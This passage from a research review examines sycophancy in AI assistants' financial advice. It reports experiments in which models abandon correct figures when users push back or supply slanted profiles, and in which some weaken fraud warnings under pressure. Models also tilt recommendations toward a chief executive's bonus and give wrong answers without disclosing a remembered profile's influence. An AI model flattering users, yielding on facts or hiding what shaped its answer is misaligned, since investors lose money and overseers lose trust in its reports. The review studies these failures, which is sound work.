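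If approval peaks near the present level of sycophancy, training on approval wouldn't keep making assistants more flattering, but it could stop a company from making them more objective. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models to the level users prefer. Their experiment shows that, on questions with a correct answer, advice at this level is better than no advice, but it doesn't show whether a more balanced assistant would be better still.

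The topics also differ, and being told that you wronged a friend hurts more than being told that you misjudged a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-regard is at stake. Nearly all of their participants also had little attachment to their first view. They had only just read about the decision, and about 86% opened the chat with an unedited default message describing them as "leaning" one way. The investor who has spent weeks reading about a battery maker may react more like the people who discussed their own conflicts, because criticism of her plan is partly criticism of her judgement.

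Conlon and Schwardmann's participants often earned more by deciding well, which gave them an incentive to value a counterargument. In the conflict experiments, participants lost no money if they liked a bad answer. An investor has plenty of money at stake, but that incentive may be weaker for her because she rates the reply long before she learns the result.

People's preferences probably also depend on what they want from the assistant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' own posts about ChatGPT. Some who wanted accurate analysis said they trusted it less because it gave way to their corrections, while others valued its validation, in some cases as a kind of therapy. But only about 1.3% of the discussions raised a problem with trust, so this distrust may be too rare to affect average ratings much.

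The MIT project that distinguishes numerical from verbal sycophancy could answer more of this question. According to LaMontagne, the researchers plan to vary both kinds and measure the quality of people's decisions and how much they rely on the advice. They are focusing on economically important decisions, and they think some sycophancy may help people who lack confidence and trust AI too little. They have not yet reported results.

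### Human advisers and their clients

Human advisers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to pose as clients with different portfolios. The meetings took place in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012). Some auditors posed as clients who chased recent returns, a mistake that tends to earn advisers money. Others held shares in a single company or index funds with very low fees, which earn advisers little.

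Competition generally did not lead advisers to correct their clients' mistakes, a possibility Mullainathan and colleagues had noted in a 2010 draft. Advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended expensive, actively managed funds, even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

The advisers reinforced clients' mistakes when doing so earned them money, but they also argued against a sensible portfolio that didn't, so they were not simply telling clients what they wanted to hear. An adviser on commission would have a reason to talk the investor out of putting everything into the battery maker, though perhaps only to sell her an overpriced fund instead. An assistant trained on her approval has no such reason and is more likely to leave the mistake uncorrected. The audit is therefore good evidence that advisers follow their incentives, but weak evidence that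 clients prefer bad advice.

Good advice can also fail because people don't take it. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya et al., 2012) reports what happened when a large German brokerage offered unbiased advice to about 8,000 customers. Only about 5% accepted, those who most needed the advice were the least likely to accept, and those who did accept hardly followed it. This doesn't show that the customers wanted worse advice, since they may have been busy or suspicious of a free offer. But it is a reason not to ignore approval altogether. An assistant that is right 90% of the time and persuades 10% of its users improves fewer decisions than one that is right 80% of the time and persuades half of them, although the second also leads more people into mistakes.

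*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) offers a model of why clients might stay with advisers who cost them money. In the model, trust makes investing feel less risky, so a nervous client will invest through a manager she trusts and pay more than the service costs to provide. She may still be better off than if she had not invested. But when clients have mistaken expectations about returns, the same trust leads managers to pander to those expectations instead of correcting them. If the same holds for an assistant, the investor's trust in it could make the battery maker's shares feel safer to her, even if everything it told her about the company was true.

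## Do assistants bend financial answers to the investor's beliefs?

An investor's trust in an assistant harms her most if its answers drift towards what she already believes, and in finance tests they sometimes do. Models have abandoned correct figures from company accounts to match a user's profile, but they have mostly kept warning people about frauds, however keen they were to invest. The same model can do well in one of these tests and badly in the other.

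### When the user disputes an answer

Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on FinanceBench and Finance Agent, the two sets of questions about company filings, under three kinds of pressure. In the first, the user told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked it to try again. In the second, the user also proposed a different answer, which was wrong. In the third, the user did not dispute anything, but the model received a profile of the user that contradicted the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of FinanceBench questions each model got right.

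| Model | No pressure | Told it is wrong | Offered a rival answer | Given an opposing profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% | 83% | 84% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 72% | 45% | 62% or 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 76% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81% | 73% | 70% | 27% |
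| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

The average model's score fell by 6 points when the user said its answer was wrong and by about 12 when the user proposed a rival answer. Zhao and colleagues call these drops "low to modest", which is fair for the average but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score fell from 87% to 45% when the user proposed a rival answer. Their description fits Finance Agent less well, because a rival answer lowered the average score there by about 15 points, from 52% without pressure. That is not far short of the 20-point drop caused by the profile. Kimi K2 Thinking's score fell from 50% to 22%. Real investors who dispute an answer often have another one in mind, so the rival-answer results probably matter more than those for a bare objection.

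GPT-5.2's score rose from 87% to 91% after the objection, probably because it got a second try at questions it had missed. Other models may also have corrected mistakes this way. If so, the net scores understate how often those models gave up right answers.

Models have done worse in tests outside finance. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which a user simply stating an opinion led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time, averaged over seven model families. That figure measures agreement, not lost accuracy, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a model answering a FinanceBench question is given the relevant filing, which may make it easier to keep to a correct figure.

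Some of the figures are uncertain because they differ between the paper's tables. Sonnet 4.5's score with the opposing profile is 62% in one table and 45% in two others. Since 45% is also its score with a rival answer, the two figures may have been swapped in the first table. If so, the profile lowered the score to 45%, and the rival answer lowered it only to 62%. Sonnet 4.5 would still look weak against rival answers, because they lowered its Finance Agent score from 62% to 36%. Gemini 3 Pro's profile score on Finance Agent is either 12% or 20%, depending on the table, and DeepSeek's is either 12% or 6%.

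Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, though they note that scores on Finance Agent vary somewhat. They work for Writer, Inc., which sells AI systems to businesses. They tested only other companies' models, and Writer could gain from evidence that such models need extra safeguards.

### When the assistant knows what the user thinks

The profile lowered scores by far the most on FinanceBench, where it cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 83% to 24%. Gemini still scored 83% with an irrelevant profile, so the extra text didn't cause the drop.

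These results are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. A language model wrote each profile after seeing the reference answer, with instructions to keep the profile realistic but sway the assistant away from that answer. The tested model read the profile before giving any answer. Few real investors would describe themselves in a way so closely tailored to skew the answer to their next question.

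In another version, the model received the profile through a memory tool, as an assistant that remembers its users might. Some models were more accurate on FinanceBench this way than when the profile was in the prompt. GPT-5.2 scored 79% instead of 49%, and Opus 4.5 scored 73% instead of 55%. DeepSeek barely improved, from 32% to 33%. But on Finance Agent, neither Claude model disclosed the profile's influence in any of its wrong answers, so an investor would not have known that something she said in an earlier conversation had affected the figure she was given.

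Some of these profiles included legitimate requests for tailored advice, so following them wasn't always sycophantic. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) argues that an investing assistant should respect a client's risk tolerance and way of analysing investments, but challenge her when the evidence contradicts her view or when she breaks her own rules.

The Palantir profile contains both a choice of method, that growth should be calculated from adjusted figures, and a claim of fact, that the result is about 15–17%. A good assistant could report the standard calculation, give the analyst's version beside it and explain the difference.

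The disclosure figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the lost accuracy came from following instructions. Suppose every wrong answer that disclosed the profile's influence was legitimate, because the user could see what the model had done. With the profile in its prompt, GPT-5.2 got 51% of FinanceBench questions wrong and didn't disclose the profile's influence in 76% of those cases. So 39% of all its answers were wrong with no disclosure, three times its 13% error rate without a profile. For Gemini 3 Pro, the equivalent rise is from 17% to 40%. On this generous assumption, instruction-following would explain about a third of GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy and three-fifths of Gemini's. Some of the undisclosed errors may also have come from following instructions, but the user couldn't have told them from ordinary mistakes.

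### Three attempts to limit the damage

Zhao and colleagues first tried a filter, in which a second language model removed biased preferences before the main model saw them. The filter raised the average FinanceBench score from 38% to 65%, recovering about three-fifths of the lost accuracy, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 24% to 61%. It missed some planted preferences because they were technical and hard to recognise as biased.

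A personal investor would need a more selective filter. It should remove her certainty that the battery maker cannot fail but keep her plan to buy a flat in two years. If the filter also removed her plan, the assistant might give advice that is sensible for other investors but not for her.

The second remedy was to label the profile with a reliability score of 0.05 out of 1 and the relevant documents with 0.95. Opus 4.5 improved from 55% to 83% and GPT-5.2 from 49% to 65%, but GPT-5 Nano did not improve. The method also assumes that somebody already knows which information is unreliable. It would be reasonable to score an audited report above a user's recollection of it, but the choice would often be between two plausible opinions.

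Retraining made little difference. The researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, on finance examples, half of which contained planted preferences. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 38% with an opposing profile and fell from 32% to 31% with the profile in memory. The training was only one pass over a small set of examples, so more training or a larger model might produce better results.

### When the investor is keen on a fraud

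Powdthavee found that an investor's enthusiasm did not weaken assistants' warnings about fraud, despite expecting that it would. The experiment covered seven models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3. The investor asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations, and in the other half called the opportunity exciting and said they were already fairly keen. For the six investments that no adviser should endorse, the average warning intensity was 4.57 out of 5 for the neutral investor and 4.64 for the keen one.

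Both versions ended by asking whether the investment was legitimate, what its main risks or red flags were, and whether to proceed. An assistant asked for red flags is likely to list some, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to an investor who asked only how to open an account.

Powdthavee also had 1,201 American adults play a knowledgeable adviser. They endorsed the fraudulent investments 13.3% of the time when the investor was neutral and 14.1% when the investor was keen, whereas the models endorsed none in their first replies. Most of these people did well on a short test of financial literacy, but they weren't professional advisers, so the comparison is between the models and the kind of well-informed friend an investor might otherwise ask.

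The models' score of zero depends on GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as an endorsement, so it is less certain than it looks. The Claude model re-marked 250 replies from all stages of the conversations and found endorsements in 20.0% of them, while GPT-4o had found them in 3.2%. Only 22 of those replies concerned safe funds, so at least 28 of the 50 endorsements Claude found were for risky or fraudulent investments. Both judges agreed perfectly on whether a warning was present, so some replies probably warned the investor but also suggested how to go ahead.

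The models endorsed sound investments 44.1% of the time and people did so 78.3% of the time, but the judge did not count a reply as an endorsement if it told the investor to check with a professional first. The models almost never warned about these funds, so they seem to have avoided recommending anything rather than objected to the funds. Even so, a beginner who asks about a cheap index fund and gets neither a yes nor a no may leave long-term savings in cash for years.

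After the first reply, the investor applied more pressure. For example, the investor might claim to have done more research, mention a friend who was pleased with a similar investment, or say that someone in finance approved. The models reacted very differently:

| Model | Average change in warning intensity after pressure |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −2.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o | −0.52 |
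| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |

In one conversation, GPT-4o mini warned an investor about a fund that claimed to have earned 12% a year for nine years, with no losing year even in the 2008 crisis. When the investor claimed to have done more research, the model dropped its warning and supplied a checklist for how to proceed. But GPT-4o, which graded the responses, found that models switched to endorsing an investment in only 9 of 3,350 cases.

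Every conversation included pressure in the second message, so there was no control to show how much a warning would weaken in an ordinary follow-up. A model may leave out a warning because it has already given it. This could explain GPT-4o's small decline, but it is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o mini's, which was more than four times as large.

How the investor asked the final question affected the models' warnings more than the kind of pressure that came before it. Models strengthened their warnings when the investor asked for a specific reason not to go ahead, and weakened them when the investor expressed strong feelings about the investment and asked what it would take to win the model's support. Asking for a specific reason not to go ahead is therefore the better choice for any investor.

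A developer's instructions can weaken warnings too. Powdthavee instructed four of the models to maximise satisfaction and match the user's energy and enthusiasm. Warning intensity fell by 0.44 points for keen investors and 0.24 points for neutral ones, with the largest declines in GPT-4o mini and Gemini. This part of the experiment is the closest to tuning for approval, though it changed the models' instructions and not their training.

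### When someone else stands to gain

A model may also favour a person's interests without being told that person's opinion. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional maker of cleaning chemicals should cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if annual operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to exceed that target, and in others it was $30,000 short, so a cut could secure the bonus but reduce future sales.

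The researchers varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and instructed all the models to be objective. Models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe. Some of that increase could be a reasonable response to a shortfall, so it has to be compared with the increase in the other groups, which was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. The estimated effect of reporting to the chief executive instead of the auditor is therefore 3.8 points (8.1 minus 4.3).

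That effect is modest and uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.065 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only chance differences in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test, which counts both directions, gives 0.129, and the 95% range is −1.1 to 8.6 points. Combining the board and auditor groups gives a slightly stronger result, a difference of 4.2 points with a two-sided p-value of 0.055. The pattern did not appear for an equipment purchase that couldn't affect the bonus, which suggests that the models were at least responding to the profit target.

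A follow-up that varied who received the bonus produced better evidence. Four models, all reporting to the chief executive, cut 12.2 points more when the chief executive's bonus was at risk, but 4.2 points more when another executive's was. The 8.0-point gap (one-sided p = 0.008) was positive for every model.

Another result in the same follow-up is harder to explain by loyalty. The models cut 13.6 points more when nobody would receive a bonus and the company would only meet the forecast it had given shareholders. This version is less comparable, according to So and Imas, because it changes the target's purpose as well as its beneficiary. Still, the models may have treated any target as worth reaching unless they learned that it belonged to someone they didn't work for.

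In another follow-up, the researchers told the models how much future value a cut would destroy. The effect grew to 7.8 points, but mainly because models reporting to the auditor became more resistant to cuts. Those reporting to the chief executive cut only 0.9 points more when the bonus was at risk. The 7.8-point figure also excludes DeepSeek R1, which the researchers dropped from the main analysis after seeing a strong effect in the opposite direction. Including it reduces the effect to 4.2 points.

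Five of the eight models in the main experiment cut significantly more for the chief executive when the bonus was at risk. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not. This proportion is weak evidence about assistants in general, because So and Imas chose the models after pilot tests to include some they expected to respond and some they didn't.

A newer experiment found that models resist some kinds of workplace influence. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested twelve model settings in the role of an auditor estimating uncertain amounts, such as how much customers would fail to pay. Someone then called the estimate too high or too low without offering new evidence. The models revised their estimates for the partner in charge, colleagues and a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings they did not do so for the client's finance chief. They revised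 less when the challenge came with a career inducement, which they described as a threat to their independence. Because there was no correct estimate, the experiment measured how much the estimates changed, not whether they became less accurate.

So and Imas's models responded to a bonus, while Wang's resisted an inducement. This may be because models resist a conflict of interest once it is obvious. Wang's inducement was attached to the challenge itself, whereas So and Imas's bonus appeared in a background document. When So and Imas told four models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence them, its effect fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. Just asking them to list any conflicts reduced the effect by 2.4 points, which could be chance.

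This matters most for an assistant that works for someone other than the investor. If a bank configured its assistant to report to a sales manager whose bonus depended on fund sales, the assistant might favour those funds without being told to. None of these experiments tested that case.

### Why the results differ

How clear the right answer is can't by itself explain the differences. The growth rate in a company's accounts is at least as definite as the signs of a fraud, yet models gave way much more readily on the growth rate. In the fraud experiment, pressure also didn't weaken warnings more when the signs of fraud were subtler.

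Danger may matter as much as clarity. Powdthavee suggests that safety training takes priority over being helpful, and that this may stop a model from giving way when it recognises a fraud. Adopting an analyst's growth rate looks harmless by comparison. If Powdthavee's suggestion is right, an honest battery maker is a harder case than a fake fund, because putting a house deposit into it is dangerous for this investor but not in general.

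The studies also differed in the kind of pressure users applied. Powdthavee's investors expressed feelings or made vague claims to have done research, while many of Zhao and colleagues' users supplied a specific alternative figure or method, which a model has some reason to treat as information. The profile also came before the model's first answer, so the model could agree without contradicting itself.

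Models differ widely, but one that does well on one test can do badly on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the strongest fraud warnings of the seven models Powdthavee tested and strengthened them slightly under pressure, but its score on Finance Agent fell by about two-fifths when users proposed rival answers. GPT-5.2 withstood rival answers on both question sets but lost 38 points on FinanceBench when it was given a profile. A company choosing an assistant for investors would have to test it on the kind of question and pressure the company expects.

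None of these experiments isolates approval training as the cause, because they compare finished commercial models that differ in size, training data and safety training as well as in how their developers used people's preferences. So and Imas say that their comparison doesn't identify which training practices account for the differences. Researchers could make progress by repeating the stage-by-stage tests that Yang and colleagues ran on open models, but with financial questions.

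### Questions without one right answer

There is no single correct amount to hold in shares, and good advice often involves following the client. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examined how models' advice changes when the same client answers questions about risk more than once. The client's answers naturally vary a little, and the models' recommended allocation to shares moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average. For an investor with $40,000, that would shift $4,000 to $6,400 between shares and safer investments.

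Suitability requires the models to consider a client's tolerance for risk, so they weren't necessarily flattering anyone, but they gave a great deal of weight to an unreliable measure of it. Telling them to trust the answers less created a different problem, because they then advised putting 22% in shares, instead of 4%, for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. The study recommends gathering more information from the client. For this investor, asking when she needs the money would help more than asking again how adventurous she feels.

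An assistant can also stick too firmly to its own opinion. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models investment scenarios with balanced and unbalanced arguments, and found that the models could keep favoring their own views despite evidence against them. Training a model simply to resist users could make this worse, because users sometimes present real evidence.

Tests have begun to cover the mistake of putting everything into one investment. *ShiJianBench* (2026), which scores whole conversations with an investment adviser, gives no credit to an adviser that urges a client to go "all-in" without checking whether this suits her. But an assistant can also do harm by objecting at first and then falling silent once the client insists, as GPT-4o mini did about the suspicious fund, and this might not break the rule.

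The best evidence on newer models, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covers personal finance only in passing. It describes about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. About 11% concerned personal finance, which includes credit card debt as well as investing. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, and in 18% of those where the user pushed back. Anthropic singled out only relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%) as exceptions, so the rate for personal finance was presumably closer to the 9% average.

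Anthropic also reports that two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, were less sycophantic across guidance topics than their predecessors. In the test, the models continued real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic, which makes it harder to change course. Anthropic was testing its own products and used another Claude model as the grader, and the results don't include a separate figure for finance.

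No published study appears to have tested whether current models answer differently about a concentrated holding or an attempt to time the market when the investor expresses conviction. The fraud results are least reassuring in these cases. The battery maker is a legitimate company, a confident argument for buying its shares is easy to write, and there may be no obvious danger to stop a model from agreeing.

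## How good is the investment advice of today's assistants?

Most people who ask an assistant about money don't dispute its answer or give it a profile designed to mislead it. When they ask a general question, current assistants mostly give the standard advice to keep some cash and buy broad funds. The assistants do worse when people ask which shares to buy, and their answers about tax and pensions often leave something out. Developers have trained all of these assistants with human feedback, so their advice reflects that training along with everything else developers do. Many of their mistakes seem to have causes other than human feedback.

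### Following the advice for a lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues estimated what would happen to people who followed an assistant's advice every year of their adult lives. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an assistant, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and save, and one asking how to invest. They then removed replies that looked AI-written or were too vague, which left 952 people.

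The simulation runs one year at a time. It takes an invented person with a given age, income, job and savings, and finds a message from a respondent in a similar position. The researchers put the invented person's figures into the message and send it to GPT-5.2. A second model converts the reply into amounts to spend, to save and to put into each of four types of investment. The invented person follows the advice. Over the next year the market moves and she may lose her job, and then she asks again with new figures. GPT-5.2 has no memory of the earlier advice.

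If people followed the advice, almost everyone would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many respondents of all ages reported having little. Nearly everyone would own shares, mainly through diversified funds, and would keep a smaller proportion of their savings in shares after 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

Choukhmane and colleagues argue that nobody should have assumed the advice would be good. Developers optimise robo-advisers (automated services that choose a portfolio from a short questionnaire) to improve household finances, but they don't optimise general-purpose assistants for this. GPT-5.2 steered most respondents away from their existing habits, which an assistant built for engagement might have endorsed. However much weight OpenAI gives to approval, the model still recommends dull funds. These results are weaker evidence of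 how it would advise people with strong convictions, because the respondents were writing for a survey and none of them argued with the reply.

The advice was weaker on the details. It relied on round numbers and fixed rules for withdrawing money in retirement, and would have led retirees to spend too little of their savings. It also let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them.

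GPT-5.2 gave poor advice about job loss. It recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough ready savings to avoid them. Suppose six months without work costs someone $15,000 after unemployment benefit. Spread over the next thirty years, ignoring interest, that is about $42 a month, so a person with savings could keep spending almost as before. Cutting back further might be reasonable in case the next job pays less or takes longer to find, but the recommended cuts were too sharp even by the standard of the researchers' model, which includes spells of unemployment.

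Few people who have just lost a job want to hear that they should slash their spending, so this mistake doesn't look like flattery. It could still come from approval tuning, because raters who don't have to follow the advice may like it for sounding prudent.

The advice also depended on who had written the message. Average wealth at 60 was about 4–6% higher when the simulation used only messages from men, from people with more financial knowledge, or from people who had already used AI for financial guidance. IBTimes UK's *AI Gives Better Financial Advice Than Expected, Researchers Say* puts the gap between men and women at roughly $50,000. It also says that the more knowledgeable and experienced users received "better advice", but higher average wealth doesn't show that. GPT-5.2 recommended more shares for men and for knowledgeable users, which raises average wealth but also risk. It recommended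 higher saving for experienced users, which would have left them less to spend before 60.

To find the source of the gender gap, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommended share funds came from what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the label alone. The label's effect looks more like a stereotype than an attempt to please, though a model might also have learned that men tend to like bolder answers. For single shares and crypto, the whole gap came from the messages. GPT-5.2 may have been tailoring its advice to real differences in what people wanted or giving way to their enthusiasm, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

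### What people did with their money

Simulated investors follow every recommendation, but real investors may ignore good advice. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) linked people's conversations with an assistant to their trades and holdings. The data came from Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger considered whether sound advice might make portfolios more diversified, whether easier research might encourage people to pick shares, or whether sycophantic answers might leave people doing what they already did.

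The first effect was stronger. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to single shares by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced what Baldinger calls return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points. Return loss is the expected return an investor gives up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio instead of a diversified one with the same risk.

In a hypothetical example, a single share is twice as volatile as a broad fund, but both are expected to earn 5 percentage points more than cash. An investor with half her money in the share and half in cash has a portfolio as volatile as the fund, but expects to earn only 2.5 points more than cash. Her return loss is the 2.5-point difference between the two expected returns, or 250 basis points.

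A reduction of 43 basis points is worth $172 a year in expected return on $40,000. The reduction was 101 basis points, or about $404, for the investors with the least diversified portfolios. A sycophantic assistant should have helped these investors least, because they had the most questionable choices for it to endorse.

Baldinger used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Investors began using the assistant at different times, so she could compare changes in their portfolios after they started with changes in other investors' portfolios over the same period. This removes the effect of a rising market or a general shift toward index funds, provided that the two groups' portfolios would otherwise have changed in similar ways. The main risk of bias comes from investors choosing when to start. Someone who resolves in January to sort out her finances may open the assistant and buy an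 index fund in the same week, but she might have bought the fund anyway.

Mezzi supplied the data, and Baldinger worked for it as an unpaid contractor, though she reports no financial interest in the company. Mezzi's assistant may also give better advice than a general chatbot. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, says that the data cover all of an investor's linked brokerage and retirement accounts, and he credits personalisation for the move into index funds. He supervises Baldinger's doctorate, so he isn't a neutral judge. An assistant with these data could tell an investor that three of her funds hold the same technology companies, while ChatGPT in an ordinary chat relies on what she tells it. Mezzi may also have instructed its assistant to favour diversification, and people who link their accounts to a wealth platform may be unusually willing to take advice.

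Results from another platform are less encouraging. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of 3,141 conversations from February to June 2024 between investors and a registered AI adviser built on ChatGPT models. The researchers judged portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, the return above that of cash, divided by volatility. Over the following two quarters, each extra message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower ratio, and naming a particular share was associated with a 9.5% lower ratio. The ratios were lower because the portfolios had become riskier without earning more.

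Investors who write many messages may simply want more risk. But within the same conversation, the last portfolio also did worse than the first, after investors had steered the adviser towards recent winners and fewer shares. Whether this was sycophancy depends on what the adviser told them as it complied. If someone asks for a portfolio containing the battery maker, an assistant can comply and still say that the new portfolio is riskier, whereas a sycophantic one would praise the change.

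Investors were also more likely to buy a recommended portfolio when the adviser's language was positive, with odds 43.2% higher than when it was neutral. A company that counted purchases as a sign of success would therefore have a reason to prefer a cheerful adviser, whatever the quality of the portfolio.

### When people ask for shares

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, published in 2025, reached a much harsher verdict. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and willingness to take risks. Each of the 27 combinations of model, age and attitude to risk was run ten times. They compared the resulting portfolios with a Vanguard fund that holds shares from around the world. The portfolios were riskier on all five of their measures:

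- a heavy concentration in American shares
- a concentration in a few industries
- a preference for investments that had done well recently
- too much in actively managed investments, which try to beat the market
- higher fees

Instructions meant to correct these biases only partly worked.

The models are several generations old, and the first portfolios date from about the middle of 2023. The comparison is also demanding, because an assistant would be marked down on geography for recommending a low-cost fund of American shares, which many human advisers would be happy with. The prompt asked for a table with the name, ticker symbol and amount of each investment, which encourages an assistant to list products. Choukhmane and colleagues instead let people ask in their own words.

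Age can't be the whole explanation, because newer models also recommend narrow portfolios when people ask them to pick shares. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected recommendations every day for *AI Managed Household Portfolios* and found that the portfolios were undiversified and favoured large, expensive companies whose shares had recently risen. Media attention was the main influence on whether the models recommended a company. The portfolios did not earn significantly more than shares with similar characteristics.

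According to Altiorem's summary, *AI managed household portfolios* tested models including ChatGPT 5.2 with prompts that asked either for shares that would beat a market index over a year or for active management. The same generation of ChatGPT recommended diversified funds to Choukhmane and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to what the prompts requested. A good adviser asked to beat the market would first point out that most people who try fail. Merely supplying a list is therefore a poor answer, but it is closer to obedience than to agreement with a false belief.

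Winder and colleagues blame the bias on the training data, which covers American companies and fashionable industries far more than others. Their prompts expressed no opinion about any company or country, so the models had no stated view to agree with. If media coverage is the cause, the bias should already appear in a base model, before any training on approval. If it appeared only after preference training, raters' taste for famous names would be the more likely explanation.

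### A test that assistants failed 57% of the time

In September 2026, Saturn, a British company that supplies technology to more than 750 financial advice firms, published a test of chatbots called *Artificial Authority*. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Excluding one model that had since been retired, the models passed 43% of the time.

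| Group or model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 43% |
| Easiest questions | 54% |
| Hard questions | 12% |
| Paid models | 51% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best overall) | 61% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (best free model) | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 18% |

The headline figure of 57% includes incomplete answers as well as wrong ones. To pass, an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. This is a strict standard for long answers. If an answer needs eight items and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the model will pass only 43% of the time.

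Omissions accounted for most of the failures. Of the failed answers, 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in other ways. Together these make up about 32% of all answers. Invented rules caused 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers), and out-of-date rules caused 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers). Describing the models as "wrong most of the time" is therefore misleading, although an omission can still be expensive, for instance if someone misses a tax deadline.

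Saturn's customers are financial advisers, who compete with free chatbots for people's trust, so the company has an interest in the result. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, and the hard ones combined several tax rules with precise figures. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether assistants recommend suitable investments. But the low scores on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, suggest that poor arithmetic isn't the only problem.

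Approval training probably doesn't explain most of these failures. Anthropic made both the best model overall and the worst free one, and the obvious difference between them is capability. Preference training could still contribute if raters like short, tidy answers that leave out exceptions. Researchers could check this by counting omissions before and after preference training, on questions in which the user expresses no opinion.

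### A cheerful picture

A model can estimate the odds correctly and still make a choice that doesn't fit them. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a share. The share was either good, paying $10 three-quarters of the time and losing $10 otherwise, or bad, with those chances reversed. The models had to work out from past payoffs whether the share was good or bad.

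A good share earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5. If p is the probability that the share is good, its expected payoff is 5p − 5(1 − p), or 10p − 5, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. Starting from even odds, one $10 payoff raises p to 0.75, so a model maximizing its expected earnings should still take the bond. A second $10 payoff raises p to 0.90, and the share becomes the better choice.

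Before each choice, Zheng showed the models an unrelated picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a sports team losing, and asked them what it brought to mind. Positive pictures made the models 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the share than negative ones did. Yet their stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. Telling the models to base their choices on their own probability estimates did not remove the effect.

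Knowledge and choice are not completely separate, because the estimate also shifted when Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the picture. The explanation that fits both results is that a picture brings up related text, which influences whatever answer comes next. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models and strongest when a model was unsure.

This resembles sycophancy, because an excited investor's message is full of positive associations. But the pictures in the experiment didn't express anyone's opinion about the share, and the instructions stated that they were irrelevant. A test could distinguish the two explanations by having an investor describe her friend's wedding and then say that she thinks shares are overpriced. A sycophantic model would become more cautious to match her opinion, while a model swayed by association would favour shares more because of the happy story.

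Zheng also retrained GPT-4o mini on invented news stories. The model chose the share 59% of the time after training on positive stories and 34% after training on negative ones. Invented restaurant reviews had a smaller effect in the same direction, 51% against 42%. Training an assistant to sound upbeat because users like upbeat replies might therefore make its investment advice riskier, even if no user ever rated an answer about money. This is a guess, because Zheng retrained the model on text and not on user approval.

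### A client who changes her answer

Advice can also change sharply because an assistant relies too heavily on one questionnaire answer. *Same Person, Different Advice*, an October 2026 audit of how advice varies with stated risk tolerance, used a survey that asked American households the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. In 41% of households, the same person gave a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the details of 800 households and changed only that answer.

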